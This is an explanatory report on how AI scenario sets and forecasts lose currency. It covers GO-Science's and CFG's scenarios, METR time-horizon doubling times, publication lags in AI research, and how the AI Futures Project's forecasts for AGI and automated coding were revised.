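# How AI scenarios and forecasts go out of date, and how they can be kept useful

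## What scenario exercises are, and what it means for one to be out of date

A scenario exercise is a method of planning for a future that nobody can forecast with confidence. Its authors write several short accounts of how the world might look at some later date, each coherent and clearly different from the rest. Planners then ask how a policy or an investment would fare in each one. Fields such as energy and defence have long used the method, and in the past few years governments and think tanks have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). AI is a hard subject for scenario exercises because it can change a great deal in the months an exercise takes to write and review. People may use the finished document a year or two after that, and they then need to know which parts still hold.

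The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers and officials on scientific evidence, has published two sets of AI scenarios. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), mostly developed in late 2023, contains five scenarios for 2030. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slow, businesses struggle to use the tools, and investors move their money into fusion energy and quantum computing. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", highly general systems spread quickly through the economy, and one of them may be so general that nobody can evaluate it for every use. Each scenario has a narrative, scores from 1 to 5 on factors such as capability and safety, and a list of policy implications. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced this set in June 2026. Because the two titles are so similar, this report calls them the 2023 set and the 2026 set.

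GO-Science kept new British government policy out of both sets of scenarios so that a department could add its own plan and see how it held up in each future. This kind of stress test is the main use GO-Science proposes for them.

### Scenarios, forecasts and projections

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go. Authors usually write scenarios in sets, and often don't assign them probabilities. GO-Science treats likelihood as outside the scope of its 2026 set. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), gives no probabilities for its four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

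A forecast is a statement of how likely something is or when its author expects it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, made a forecast about METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. As Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, her median guess for the longest 50% time horizon on software tasks at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The same organization can produce both scenarios and forecasts. The OECD (2024) told its expert group on AI futures that its foresight unit, which drafted the four scenarios, was also working with the forecasting company Hypermind on probabilities for AI developments.

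A projection is a statement of what follows if given trends and assumptions hold. Climate scientists strictly distinguish projections from predictions. The *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms* from CPUC, the California utilities regulator, uses definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). It defines a climate prediction as an estimate of what the climate will actually do, and a climate projection as the climate's simulated response to an assumed path of emissions. Cotra's post contains both a projection and a forecast. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, and the projection continued that trend from about five hours for the best model in January to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra then judged that the recent pace might be faster than the long-run one and raised the figure to 24 hours, which turned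 it into a forecast.

Writers on AI use these words more loosely. appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* has "scenarios" in its title but uses "projections" for three accounts of the next 36 months that differ only in the speed of progress. It also has a chapter with probability assessments. This looseness is partly excusable because English has no good common word that covers both scenarios and forecasts, and "projection" is often used for that as well.

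Currency is how well a projection still matches the evidence available when somebody reads it, so a document can lose currency even if its text stays the same. The cutoff date is when the authors stopped taking in new evidence. Hobbs and colleagues state a cutoff date of October 2025 in a paper that the OECD published in February 2026. If no cutoff date is given, a reader has to infer one from passing remarks, such as the 2023 set's description of what frontier AI consisted of "as of October 2023".

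### The usual steps

GO-Science describes its method in enough detail to serve as a model. The team began with critical uncertainties, which are factors that are both highly uncertain and very important to the outcome. Through desk research and expert workshops, it identified 27 smaller uncertainties and grouped them into five: the capability of AI systems, who owns and has access to them, their safety, how widely people use them, and the geopolitical context. For each, the team wrote down two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For instance, access could be mainly controlled by big technology companies or mainly open.

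Five uncertainties with two possible outcomes each make 32 combinations. The team tested every outcome against every other and discarded combinations that were inconsistent. The experts thought, for example, that slow progress in capability went most naturally with open access, since open source developers would have time to catch up with the big laboratories. Thirteen combinations remained, and the experts voted for the five that seemed most diverse and interesting. The team then wrote the narratives, had them peer reviewed and, some time later, published them.

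Other groups build scenarios differently. Hobbs and colleagues sorted theirs by the pace of progress alone and extrapolated trends to make each one concrete. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, took ideas from several older traditions, and cites scenario work by the research organisation RAND on emerging technology, Shell on energy and the IPCC on climate.

Each of these steps fixes part of the exercise at the time it is done. The choice of uncertainties fixes which questions count as open, the extremes fix the range of answers, and the narratives start from what AI could do at the time of writing. Any of these parts can later go out of date.

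### Five ways of being out of date

1. The description of the present is stale. The 2023 set has AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, managing only "relatively basic tasks"; by February 2026, according to GO-Science's own update, the best models had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours on software tasks, against about 4 minutes in March 2024.
2. Events have left the range that the scenarios span. The low extreme for capability in the 2023 set was an AI of 2030 that could only answer when called upon, under human oversight, and the agents of 2026 were already well past that.
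3. The probabilities have shifted. Cotra published the forecast described above on 14 January 2026 and wrote on 5 March that it already felt "much too conservative".
4. A measure or definition no longer works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which METR posts its results, has carried a notice since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.
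5. The advice would now be different. The 2023 set warned policymakers about widespread automation by highly capable narrow systems, each built for a particular job, whereas in its nearest counterpart in the 2026 set the threat to jobs comes from AI that matches most people at most cognitive tasks, so a department watching specialised tools would now do better to watch the general ones.

A scenario exercise can still be useful after its facts go stale, though readers tend to dismiss a document that mentions an old model. GO-Science's 2023 scenarios treat GPT-4 as the frontier, and their example of an autonomous agent is Auto-GPT, which users complained kept getting stuck in a loop of questions and answers. Yet much of the advice still seems sound. GO-Science recommended wider AI skills and stronger international cooperation as "low regret" measures, meaning that they would help in all five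 scenarios. It also urged policymakers to make sure that developers design ways to recall or contain a model well before anyone needs them, because a model is harder to withdraw once an economy depends on it.

None of that depended on what an agent could do in 2023, and the case for recall is, if anything, stronger now that AI systems work with more autonomy. When GO-Science replaced the set, it rewrote the entire evidence base but broadly kept the critical uncertainties, which suggests that the uncertainties had dated less than the evidence. The advice on cooperation has held up less well. Cooperation is still a sensible aim, but GO-Science now expects global competition to continue, so a plan that depends on cooperation is riskier than it looked in 2023.

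Cotra's forecast aged in the opposite way. Its description of the present was accurate in January, and no result had gone outside its range by March. The newest model then had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, still below the forecast's 15-hour mark for December, but nearly ten months remained to close that gap. The forecast also became hard to check, because its median of 24 hours was above the point at which METR's tasks stopped giving reliable readings. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), though Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) end the full title of METR's own account of the update by noting that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

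Forecasters can also change their probabilities because of evidence that most readers never see. In November 2026, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at the AI developer Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the report, says the central finding was that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times, and adds that it "updated many towards shorter timelines". But Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders can therefore see that forecasts have changed but may be unable to check how much they should have changed.

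A set of scenarios with no numbers in it can also go out of date in this way, because it can still contain rough probabilities. The 2023 set, for example, lists superintelligence, an AI better than all humans at every task, among its "wildcards", which GO-Science describes as possible but not likely by 2030.

### The objection that scenarios are not predictions

Foresight practitioners can argue that scenarios don't go out of date, because a scenario describes only what could happen, whereas a forecast that gives a date can turn out to be wrong. GO-Science insists in both of its scenario sets that these are not predictions, and Hobbs and colleagues say the same of theirs. GO-Science also states that none of its scenarios will describe the real future.

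Since scenarios are not predictions, it would be unfair to mark GO-Science down because AI did not disappoint, and silly to praise it if one of the other four came true. But scenarios can still go out of date, as GO-Science acknowledges. The introduction to its 2023 set says that the scenarios are not predictions and, a few paragraphs later, warns that some aspects of them "may also soon become dated". Both can be true because publishing a scenario still means claiming that it is plausible. By plausible, GO-Science means that the experts it spoke to generally felt that these futures could happen, and they were judging from where AI stood in 2023. In "AI Disappoints", systems in 2030 still struggle with multi-step tasks, which required only slow progress from 2023 but would require AI to get worse from 2026.

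Some critical uncertainties get resolved, and a scenario that depends on an answer that proved wrong is no longer possible. For example, whether AI agents would get beyond basic tasks was an open question in 2023, and three years of data settled it. GO-Science's own account of why scenarios are useful obscures this a little. In the 2026 set, GO-Science writes that uncertainty differs from risk in that nobody can resolve it by collecting more data, which seems too strong as a general statement.

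People use scenarios to test plans, and an out-of-date scenario can mislead them. Suppose a department plans to control the risks of AI by having an official approve every output. The plan easily passes a test against "AI Disappoints", where the systems usually need close human oversight anyway. But AI systems can now plan and carry out long tasks with very little human intervention, so passing this test is no evidence that the plan would work in any future that is still possible. The department may still be more confident in the plan than it was before the test.

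An old scenario can still provoke thought in a good workshop, even if it is no longer plausible. CFG's *The future of AI* says that the think tank chose its five scenarios "not only for plausibility" but also as varied starting points for discussion. But an old scenario cannot show that a policy is resilient, which is the other thing CFG and GO-Science want scenarios for.

An out-of-date scenario rarely loses all its value. GO-Science names "Slow Burn", from its 2026 set, as the successor to "AI Disappoints". In both, progress slows, investors lose confidence, and organisations find the technology hard to absorb. Both score 1 out of 5 for capability. But in "Slow Burn", the AI of 2030 writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity, and the market slump comes in 2028 rather than 2025. A department that had used "AI Disappoints" to ask how it would cope with a collapse in AI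 investment could keep the question and most of its analysis, but it would have to redo anything that assumed AI would not be very capable.

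## How the production timetable ages a projection before it is read

Readers see a projection months or sometimes years after its evidence cutoff date. CFG and GO-Science have both published enough dates to show how that time was spent. Their scenarios came out less than three months apart in 2025, but at publication CFG's evidence was about three months old and GO-Science's was about 18 months old.

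### Two timetables

CFG started its project in August 2024. The team listed 25 factors that might shape the future of AI, narrowed them to nine, and sent a first draft of the scenarios to outside experts in September. It held structured feedback sessions in November. Some experts who couldn't attend sent comments or joined calls between January and April 2025, while the team was revising. CFG gives April 2025 as its cutoff date. The full narratives appeared on 10 July in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), and their storylines open in the middle of that year.

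The draft was therefore about two months old when the experts discussed it in November. At publication, the newest evidence was about three months old, but the last structured review had taken place eight months earlier, so anything CFG added after November had less outside scrutiny than the rest. The longest step was the five months between the feedback sessions and the cutoff.

GO-Science worked much faster at first. It wrote its 2023 scenarios to inform the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted in November 2023, and it warns that experts developed and reviewed them "swiftly" and may have missed some evidence or perspectives. The description of frontier AI dates from October 2023, so the evidence was probably only weeks old at review. The report is dated January 2024, when the evidence was three months old. GO-Science published it 15 months later, in April 2025, and replaced it in June 2026.

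| | CFG | GO-Science's 2023 set |
|---|---|---|
| Newest evidence | April 2025 | October 2023 (inferred) |
| Age at organised review | About 2 months (September draft, November sessions) | Probably a few weeks |
| Age at publication | 3 months; 8 months since the structured review | 18 months |
| Age at replacement | 20 months in December 2026, if a reader is still using it | 32 months |
| Longest step before publication | Revision after the sessions, 5 months | From finished report to publication, 15 months |

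CFG spent longer than GO-Science on drafting and consultation, but its document was still more up to date when published. A faster review would hardly have helped GO-Science, because only about three of the 18 months had passed when the report was completed in January 2024. Publishing it then would have avoided the other 15 months of delay.

When GO-Science explained in 2026 why the scenarios needed replacing, it mentioned that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a system in January 2025 that cost far less to train than its Western competitors, and that US policy had moved from prioritising safety towards growth. DeepSeek's release came in the 15 months between GO-Science finishing the 2023 set and publishing it. Departments then used the set for another 14 months until its replacement arrived.

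CFG notes that the UK scenarios came out while its own project was under way. It took them as support for its choice of technique, since GO-Science had also built its scenarios by combining uncertainties and discarding inconsistent combinations. This was a reasonable use of an 18-month-old document, because the method had aged better than the evidence.

### How much a delay matters

If a quantity doubles every d months, it doubles L/d times in L months. A figure that is L months old is therefore too low by a factor of 2^(L/d).

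The delays at publication in the table above were 3, 8 and 18 months. For comparison, METR originally estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with more tasks, gives a doubling time of 131 days, or a little over four months, for the trend since 2023.

| Age of the figure (L) | Too low by, if d = 7 months | Too low by, if d = 4 months |
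|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2^(3/7) ≈ 1.3 times | 2^(3/4) ≈ 1.7 times |
| 8 months | 2^(8/7) ≈ 2.2 times | 2^(8/4) = 4 times |
| 18 months | 2^(18/7) ≈ 6 times | 2^(18/4) ≈ 23 times |

A delay of three months is tolerable at either growth rate, and a reader could probably correct for it roughly without calculating. After 18 months, the figure is badly wrong, and the size of the error depends heavily on the doubling time, d, because halving d squares the growth factor. A reader who knows that a number is old, but not how fast the quantity has been growing, therefore cannot correct it.

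A rough check against METR's later measurements suggests that the formula's range of 6 to 23 was the right order of magnitude, if anything a little low. METR posted a result for OpenAI's o3 on 16 April 2025, twelve days before the date on GO-Science's web page. On METR's revised tasks, o3's time horizon is 121 minutes, about 35 times the 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, the frontier model in the 2023 set. On METR's original tasks, the figures are 94 and 5.4 minutes, a factor of about 17.

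The formula is less reliable over short periods because the frontier moves in jumps. At CFG's evidence cutoff in April 2025, o3 had the longest time horizon in METR's estimates, at 94 minutes on the original tasks. It still led when the paper came out three months later, on 10 July, so CFG's evidence was still current by this measure. On 6 August, METR added GPT-5, with a time horizon of 138 minutes on the same tasks, which made CFG's evidence too low by a factor of about 1.5.

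Different numbers in one document also age at different speeds. According to GO-Science, ChatGPT grew from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025, so an 18-month-old user count would be too low by a factor of about four. Capital spending by the largest technology firms somewhat more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, so an 18-month-old spending figure would be too low by a factor of 1.7 or a bit more, a much smaller error than the one for time horizons.

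This arithmetic doesn't apply to geopolitics or institutions. One of CFG's nine core factors, for example, is whether at least 20 countries, including the US and China, sign a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful AI models, and such an agreement has no doubling time. A description of international relations can stay accurate for two years and then become wrong in a day, as happened to accounts of an uncontested American lead when DeepSeek released its model. Older evidence leaves more time for such an event to have happened, and readers can only correct for this by checking whether one did.

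### Old and new figures in one document

A single cutoff date can be misleading, because authors gather material over months and don't update all of it. CFG's account of its method, which covers work up to April 2025, still lists the outcome of the November 2024 US presidential election among its 25 uncertain factors. This is harmless, since the list records how the project began and the election wasn't among the nine factors that CFG used.

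In a more consequential case, the introduction and the evidence annex of GO-Science's 2026 set imply different rates of AI progress. By the introduction's figures, the best time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one about every three months. But in the annex, GO-Science writes that the length of the tasks AI can complete is doubling approximately every seven months, and cites work from 2025. At that pace, 4 minutes in March 2024 would have grown to only about 39 minutes by February 2026.

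Most of the difference comes from the periods that the two figures cover. The seven-month estimate is fitted to models released from 2019 to early 2025, and progress was slower in the earlier years. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three periods: 196 days since 2019 (which METR rounds to seven months), 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. The last of these almost exactly matches the doubling time implied by GO-Science's two endpoints. So both of GO-Science's numbers are defensible, but the annex figure is a long-run average that the text presents as the current pace.

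METR had also changed its test for the January 2026 revision, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made growth look faster. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. The change of test explains only a small part of the gap, however. If the starting point were 8 minutes instead of 4, there would be one fewer doubling, and the implied doubling time would rise from about 3.1 months to about 3.5.

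The 12-hour figure, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, is also very uncertain. Cotra gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The same calculation gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months at the low end of that interval and 2.3 months at the high end, so noise in the last measurement cannot fully explain the gap either.

Errors in the human completion times that METR measures models against seem to matter even less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for METR knowing many of these times only roughly. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error of a plausible size could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time, because it cancels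 out when one horizon is divided by another. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would create a bias that doesn't cancel.

The starting point of the three-month figure raises a more serious doubt. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the results for 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Difficulty for AI barely changed between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GO-Science's comparison starts at 4 minutes, so nearly three of its 7.5 doublings fall within this easier range.

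A comparison that starts above that stretch gives a somewhat slower pace. The rise from o3's 121 minutes in April 2025 to 12 hours in February 2026 is about 2.6 doublings in ten months, or one every four months. Uncertainty in the 12-hour figure matters much more over such a short period, and across Cotra's interval the doubling time could be anywhere from two to seven months. Four months is only a guess, but it is probably a better guess at the pace in early 2026 than either of GO-Science's numbers.

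Starting from a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives about 32 hours by December and a three-month one gives about 120. In March, Cotra guessed that it would be over 100 hours by then, if anyone could still measure it. The doubling time also affects how readers see GO-Science's scenarios, which differ in whether progress slows, continues or takes off relative to current trends. Where progress continues, AI in 2030 completes software tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer, and a month of work is roughly 170 hours. Time horizons would reach that in 2028 if they doubled every seven months and in early 2027 if they doubled every three, so a reader who uses the faster rate might see what GO-Science calls continued progress as a slowdown.

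GO-Science partly addresses this. It warns that METR's figures come from well-defined software tasks at partial reliability, and says that its scenarios draw on many sources rather than simply extrapolating from one benchmark. An AI that succeeds half the time at month-long tasks is also less useful than one that does them reliably. Still, a department that bases its plans on the annex's seven-month figure will expect much slower AI progress than the introduction suggests.

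Even the newer figure was four months old when GO-Science published it in June 2026. By then METR had added results for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A four-month lag is a great improvement on 18 months, but with a doubling time of four months it still leaves the figure behind by a factor of two.

### The age of published AI research

Scenario teams rely on published research, which has its own production timetable. Several studies in 2026 measured how old AI models are by the time papers about them appear. The most detailed, *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026), covers 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that compared language models with each other or with some standard. For each one, Gabashvili counted the days from the release of the newest model tested to the paper's appearance online.

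The median paper tested a model that was 474 days old, or nearly 16 months. That median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell slightly to 531 in 2026. Some of the early rise was inevitable, because few of the models tested in 2023 had existed for long. The slowest tenth of papers kept getting slower, testing models more than 996 days old in 2025 and more than 1,295 days old in 2026. Of the 2026 papers whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after the successor did.

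Peer review seems to account for less than half of the delay. Among 545 journal articles that Gabashvili could analyze by submission date, the median model was 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and the median time from then to publication was 137 days. Preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review, had a median model age of 218 days. Gabashvili also compared preprints at posting with journal articles at submission and found that the preprints' models were about 109 days newer, after adjusting for the year and for how the search had found each paper. That difference disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for more factors, so it is less certain than the split between the time before and after submission. The evidence is also limited because the sample was assembled from earlier reviews and new searches, and only a third of the journal articles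 had a known submission date.

Medical research has the same problem, and its most rigorous studies test the oldest models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, 2026) analysed 11,628 PubMed records and, for about half of them, could calculate the lag between a model's release and the study that tested it. The average lag rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to about 18 in mid-2026. The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with 3 months for the median preprint.

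Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model more than the length of the trials. Among studies of model families that developers were still updating, randomised trials were no further behind than other research, but 62% of all the trials had tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of the preprints. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't fully separate choice from delay. A team that began a trial of GPT-3.5 in early 2023, when that model was still close to the frontier, and took three years to finish would also be in the discontinued group. The comparison among active families also includes only 22 trials. If the explanation is right, researchers could make trials less out of date by designing them to allow a switch to a newer model partway through.

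A new preprint can contain old evidence. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), a small audit of 40 hand-picked records, found a median model age of 56 days for preprints and 395 days for journal articles. But three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 used models that were 455 to 722 days old.

Researchers also often test models that are behind the frontier on the day of the test. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured this gap in 18,574 papers with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In the median paper, the best model tested scored 10.45 points below the best one then available, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor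 had to estimate the date. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

The missing dates are a problem for scenario authors too. Only 18.4% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full reported when the tests were done, and they estimate that about half of all abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular models tested. Someone researching a scenario can easily mistake a result about a cheap model from two years ago for evidence of what AI can do now.

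As these delays add up, the corresponding factors multiply. In Gabashvili's sample, the median journal article tested a model that was between 16 and 17 months old. If a scenario team puts that result into a draft and publishes eight months later, readers get evidence that is about two years old. That evidence would understate an ability that doubles every seven months by a factor of about 11, and one that doubles every four months by a factor of about 70. Most results in these papers are percentages of correct answers, which cannot keep doubling, so these factors indicate roughly how far the models have advanced but cannot be used to correct a score.

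Scenario teams can avoid much of this by using sources that publish faster. METR reports that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time, though it skips some models and sometimes publishes much later than it starts. CFG and GO-Science both used METR figures, and the newest one GO-Science used was more recent than almost anything a journal could have offered. The seven-month doubling time in the annex also came from METR, but it was a year older.

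## Why new evidence can move a forecast date by years

An outdated doubling time does the most damage when somebody uses it to predict when a milestone will arrive. The simplest way to forecast when AI will be able to do a job is to extend the time-horizon trend until the horizon is long enough for that job. This method is reasonable, but plausible changes to its inputs can move the date by two years or more.

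### The arithmetic of a forecast date

Let h be the best time horizon today, H the time horizon that the milestone needs, and d the doubling time in months. Both horizons must refer to the same success rate. The horizon has to double log2(H/h) times, so the wait in months is

t = d × log2(H/h)

Suppose AI can now complete tasks that take a person 1 hour, and a forecaster thinks it could replace a company's programmers once it can complete tasks of 6,000 hours, about three years of full-time work. This time horizon must then double about 12.6 times, which takes about 69 months if it doubles every 5.5 months. If the forecaster later decides that 2,000 hours is enough and that the doubling time is 4 months, the wait falls to about 44 months, and the forecast date moves about two years earlier.

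| | d = 5.5 months | d = 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| H = 6,000 hours | 69 months | 50 months |
| H = 2,000 hours | 60 months | 44 months |

Lowering H alone saves about 9 months, and shortening the doubling time d alone saves about 19. Doing both saves 25 months rather than the sum of 28, because each doubling that a lower H removes saves less time when doublings are shorter.

The doubling time, d, has a large effect on the forecast date because it multiplies the number of doublings still to come. In the top row of the table, cutting d by one month brings the date forward by more than a year. H and h are inside a logarithm, so only a large error in either would move the date as much. H is mostly guesswork, but a tenfold disagreement about it changes the date by only 3.3 doublings, or 13 to 18 months.

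Errors in h usually matter even less. The systematic error of 2.3 times that ErnestScribbler considered plausible would move the date by five to seven months. ErnestScribbler also found that time horizons rise by 28% to 47% when failed human attempts, which METR left out of its original analysis, are taken into account. That would move the date by only one to three months. The uncertainty in a single model's result can be larger. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR gives a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes, a range of about two doublings.

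The doubling time is also uncertain. With 12.6 doublings to go, METR's doubling times for the periods since 2019, 2023 and 2024 give waits of 81, 54 and 37 months, so the choice of period alone can move the forecast date by more than three and a half years. Even if a forecaster settles on the period since 2023, the confidence interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which gives a wait of 44 to 66 months.

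On METR's old tasks, the trend since 2023 would have given 68 months. Changing the tasks therefore brought this hypothetical date forward by 14 months, mostly because METR re-measured existing AI systems.

### When growth speeds up

The formula assumes that every doubling takes as long as the last. The AI Futures Project, a research group that specialises in AI timelines, drops this assumption in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The group gives three reasons why doubling times might change. Growth in computing power, investment and skilled labour could slow down, which would make doublings take longer. AI could speed up AI research, which would make them shorter. And growth in time horizons might be faster than exponential anyway, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which no exponential trend ever reaches. The group admits that this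 last argument is confusing and depends on how one interprets time horizons, and it lets users choose an exponential trend instead.

If each doubling takes a fraction r of the time of the one before, n doublings take

t = d × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

In the 69-month example, the first doubling takes 5.5 months. If each later doubling is 5% shorter than the last, the wait falls to 52 months. At 10% it falls to 40, and at 15% to 32. The required horizon now matters much less. At 10%, lowering H from 6,000 hours to 2,000 shortens the wait by under three months instead of nine, because the last doublings are so short. But the date depends heavily on r, which is very hard to measure. If doublings shrink by 5% each time, the fifth takes 81% as long as the first, a difference about as large as the error in METR's estimate of the doubling time.

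A little new evidence can then make a large difference. Suppose the last two doublings took 5.5 months and 5 months. A forecaster who thinks the doubling time has settled at 5 months would expect the next 12.6 doublings to take 63 months. One who thinks the doubling time will keep shrinking by the same proportion would expect them to take 35. The two forecasts use the same data but differ by more than two years because the forecasters interpret the half-month drop differently.

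Research automation is harder to model because it creates a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In a crude model of this loop, AI doubles the pace of progress once its time horizon reaches 100 hours. The wait in the 69-month example would then fall to 53 months, or to 44 months if the speed-up began at 10 hours. Anything that makes the first useful AI research assistants arrive earlier therefore also brings forward the later systems they help to build.

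The strength of this loop depends on what limits research. Even if AI writes all of a company's code, the company still needs computing power to run experiments. The AI Futures Model therefore treats coding separately from "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Empirical data supports only some of the model's parameters, and the group describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

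New data can also move a forecast date by years without any change to the model. Researcher Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally gave 2040 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can do intellectually. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected. According to the AI Futures Project, the same model with newer data gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, roughly a decade sooner.

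### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and superintelligence follows in 2027. Its lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. He and a co-author, Eli Lifland, have published their forecasts often enough for outsiders to trace why they changed. Most of the record comes from the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and its updates later in 2026.

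The table gives median dates, meaning dates by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. The group defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Automated Coder is a narrower milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
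|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024, drafting of *AI 2027* begins | AGI | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026, after the new model | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Before the April 2026 update | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

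**Drafting to publication.** Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. The main reason was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who estimated when AI would master a benchmark and then added time for the gaps between the benchmark and real work. This was a change in modelling. Kokotajlo added, though, that recent events had probably made the argument more convincing, and gave the slowdown in pretraining as an example. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.)

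Over the same period, Lifland's median moved seven years in the other direction. Lifland no longer remembers what caused the first three years of that shift. The other four came partly from AI doing better than expected on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, and partly from the group's own timelines model, which gave earlier dates than Lifland had expected. The two forecasters were writing the same scenario and had access to the same evidence, but they revised their dates in opposite directions and ended up much closer together.

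Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were already moving later before the group released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. In August, Kokotajlo's moved to the end of 2029, and in November it moved to 2030. In July, Lifland's moved to 2033 after corrections to the old model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In November, it moved to 2035 because of early results from the new model.

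The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. The group attributes this mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, and writes that the modelling changes affected its views more than new empirical evidence did. It had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before fully automating coding. This is the same kind of assumption as the threshold in the crude example above, where moving the start of a speed-up from 10 hours to 100 made the forecast date nine months later.

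Lifland took the model's median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder and moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Moving the date later had worked before. In April 2025 the old model's output was December 2028, and Lifland chose 2030. Kokotajlo mostly deferred to the model, despite a strong intuition that the milestone was less than five years away. In hindsight the intuition looks better, because Kokotajlo's next two revisions were both towards earlier dates.

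**April 2026.** The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The group gave four reasons:

1. It switched to METR's revised time horizons, with the new set of tasks.
2. It added results for three new models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
3. Kokotajlo shortened the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened it to 4.5.
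4. Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, having been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

Only the second reason is purely new evidence about AI progress. The first is a better measurement of progress that had mostly already happened. The third overlaps with both, because the authors shortened the doubling time in response to METR's new trend, the new models and further analysis of the old data. The fourth is a judgement that new evidence prompted. An impressive model can show that AI is already useful with a shorter horizon than people had thought necessary, but it doesn't directly show how long a horizon a future model will need.

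If a working year is 2,000 hours, Kokotajlo's changes to d and H are the same as those in the first example, which moved the date 25 months earlier. The change in doubling time accounted for about two-thirds or three-quarters of that, depending on which change is made first. Kokotajlo's actual median moved by about a year and a half. The simple formula therefore gets the size of the revision roughly right, though an exact match isn't expected because the full model also includes research automation and faster-than-exponential growth. The formula also suggests that the third reason accounted for most of the revision.

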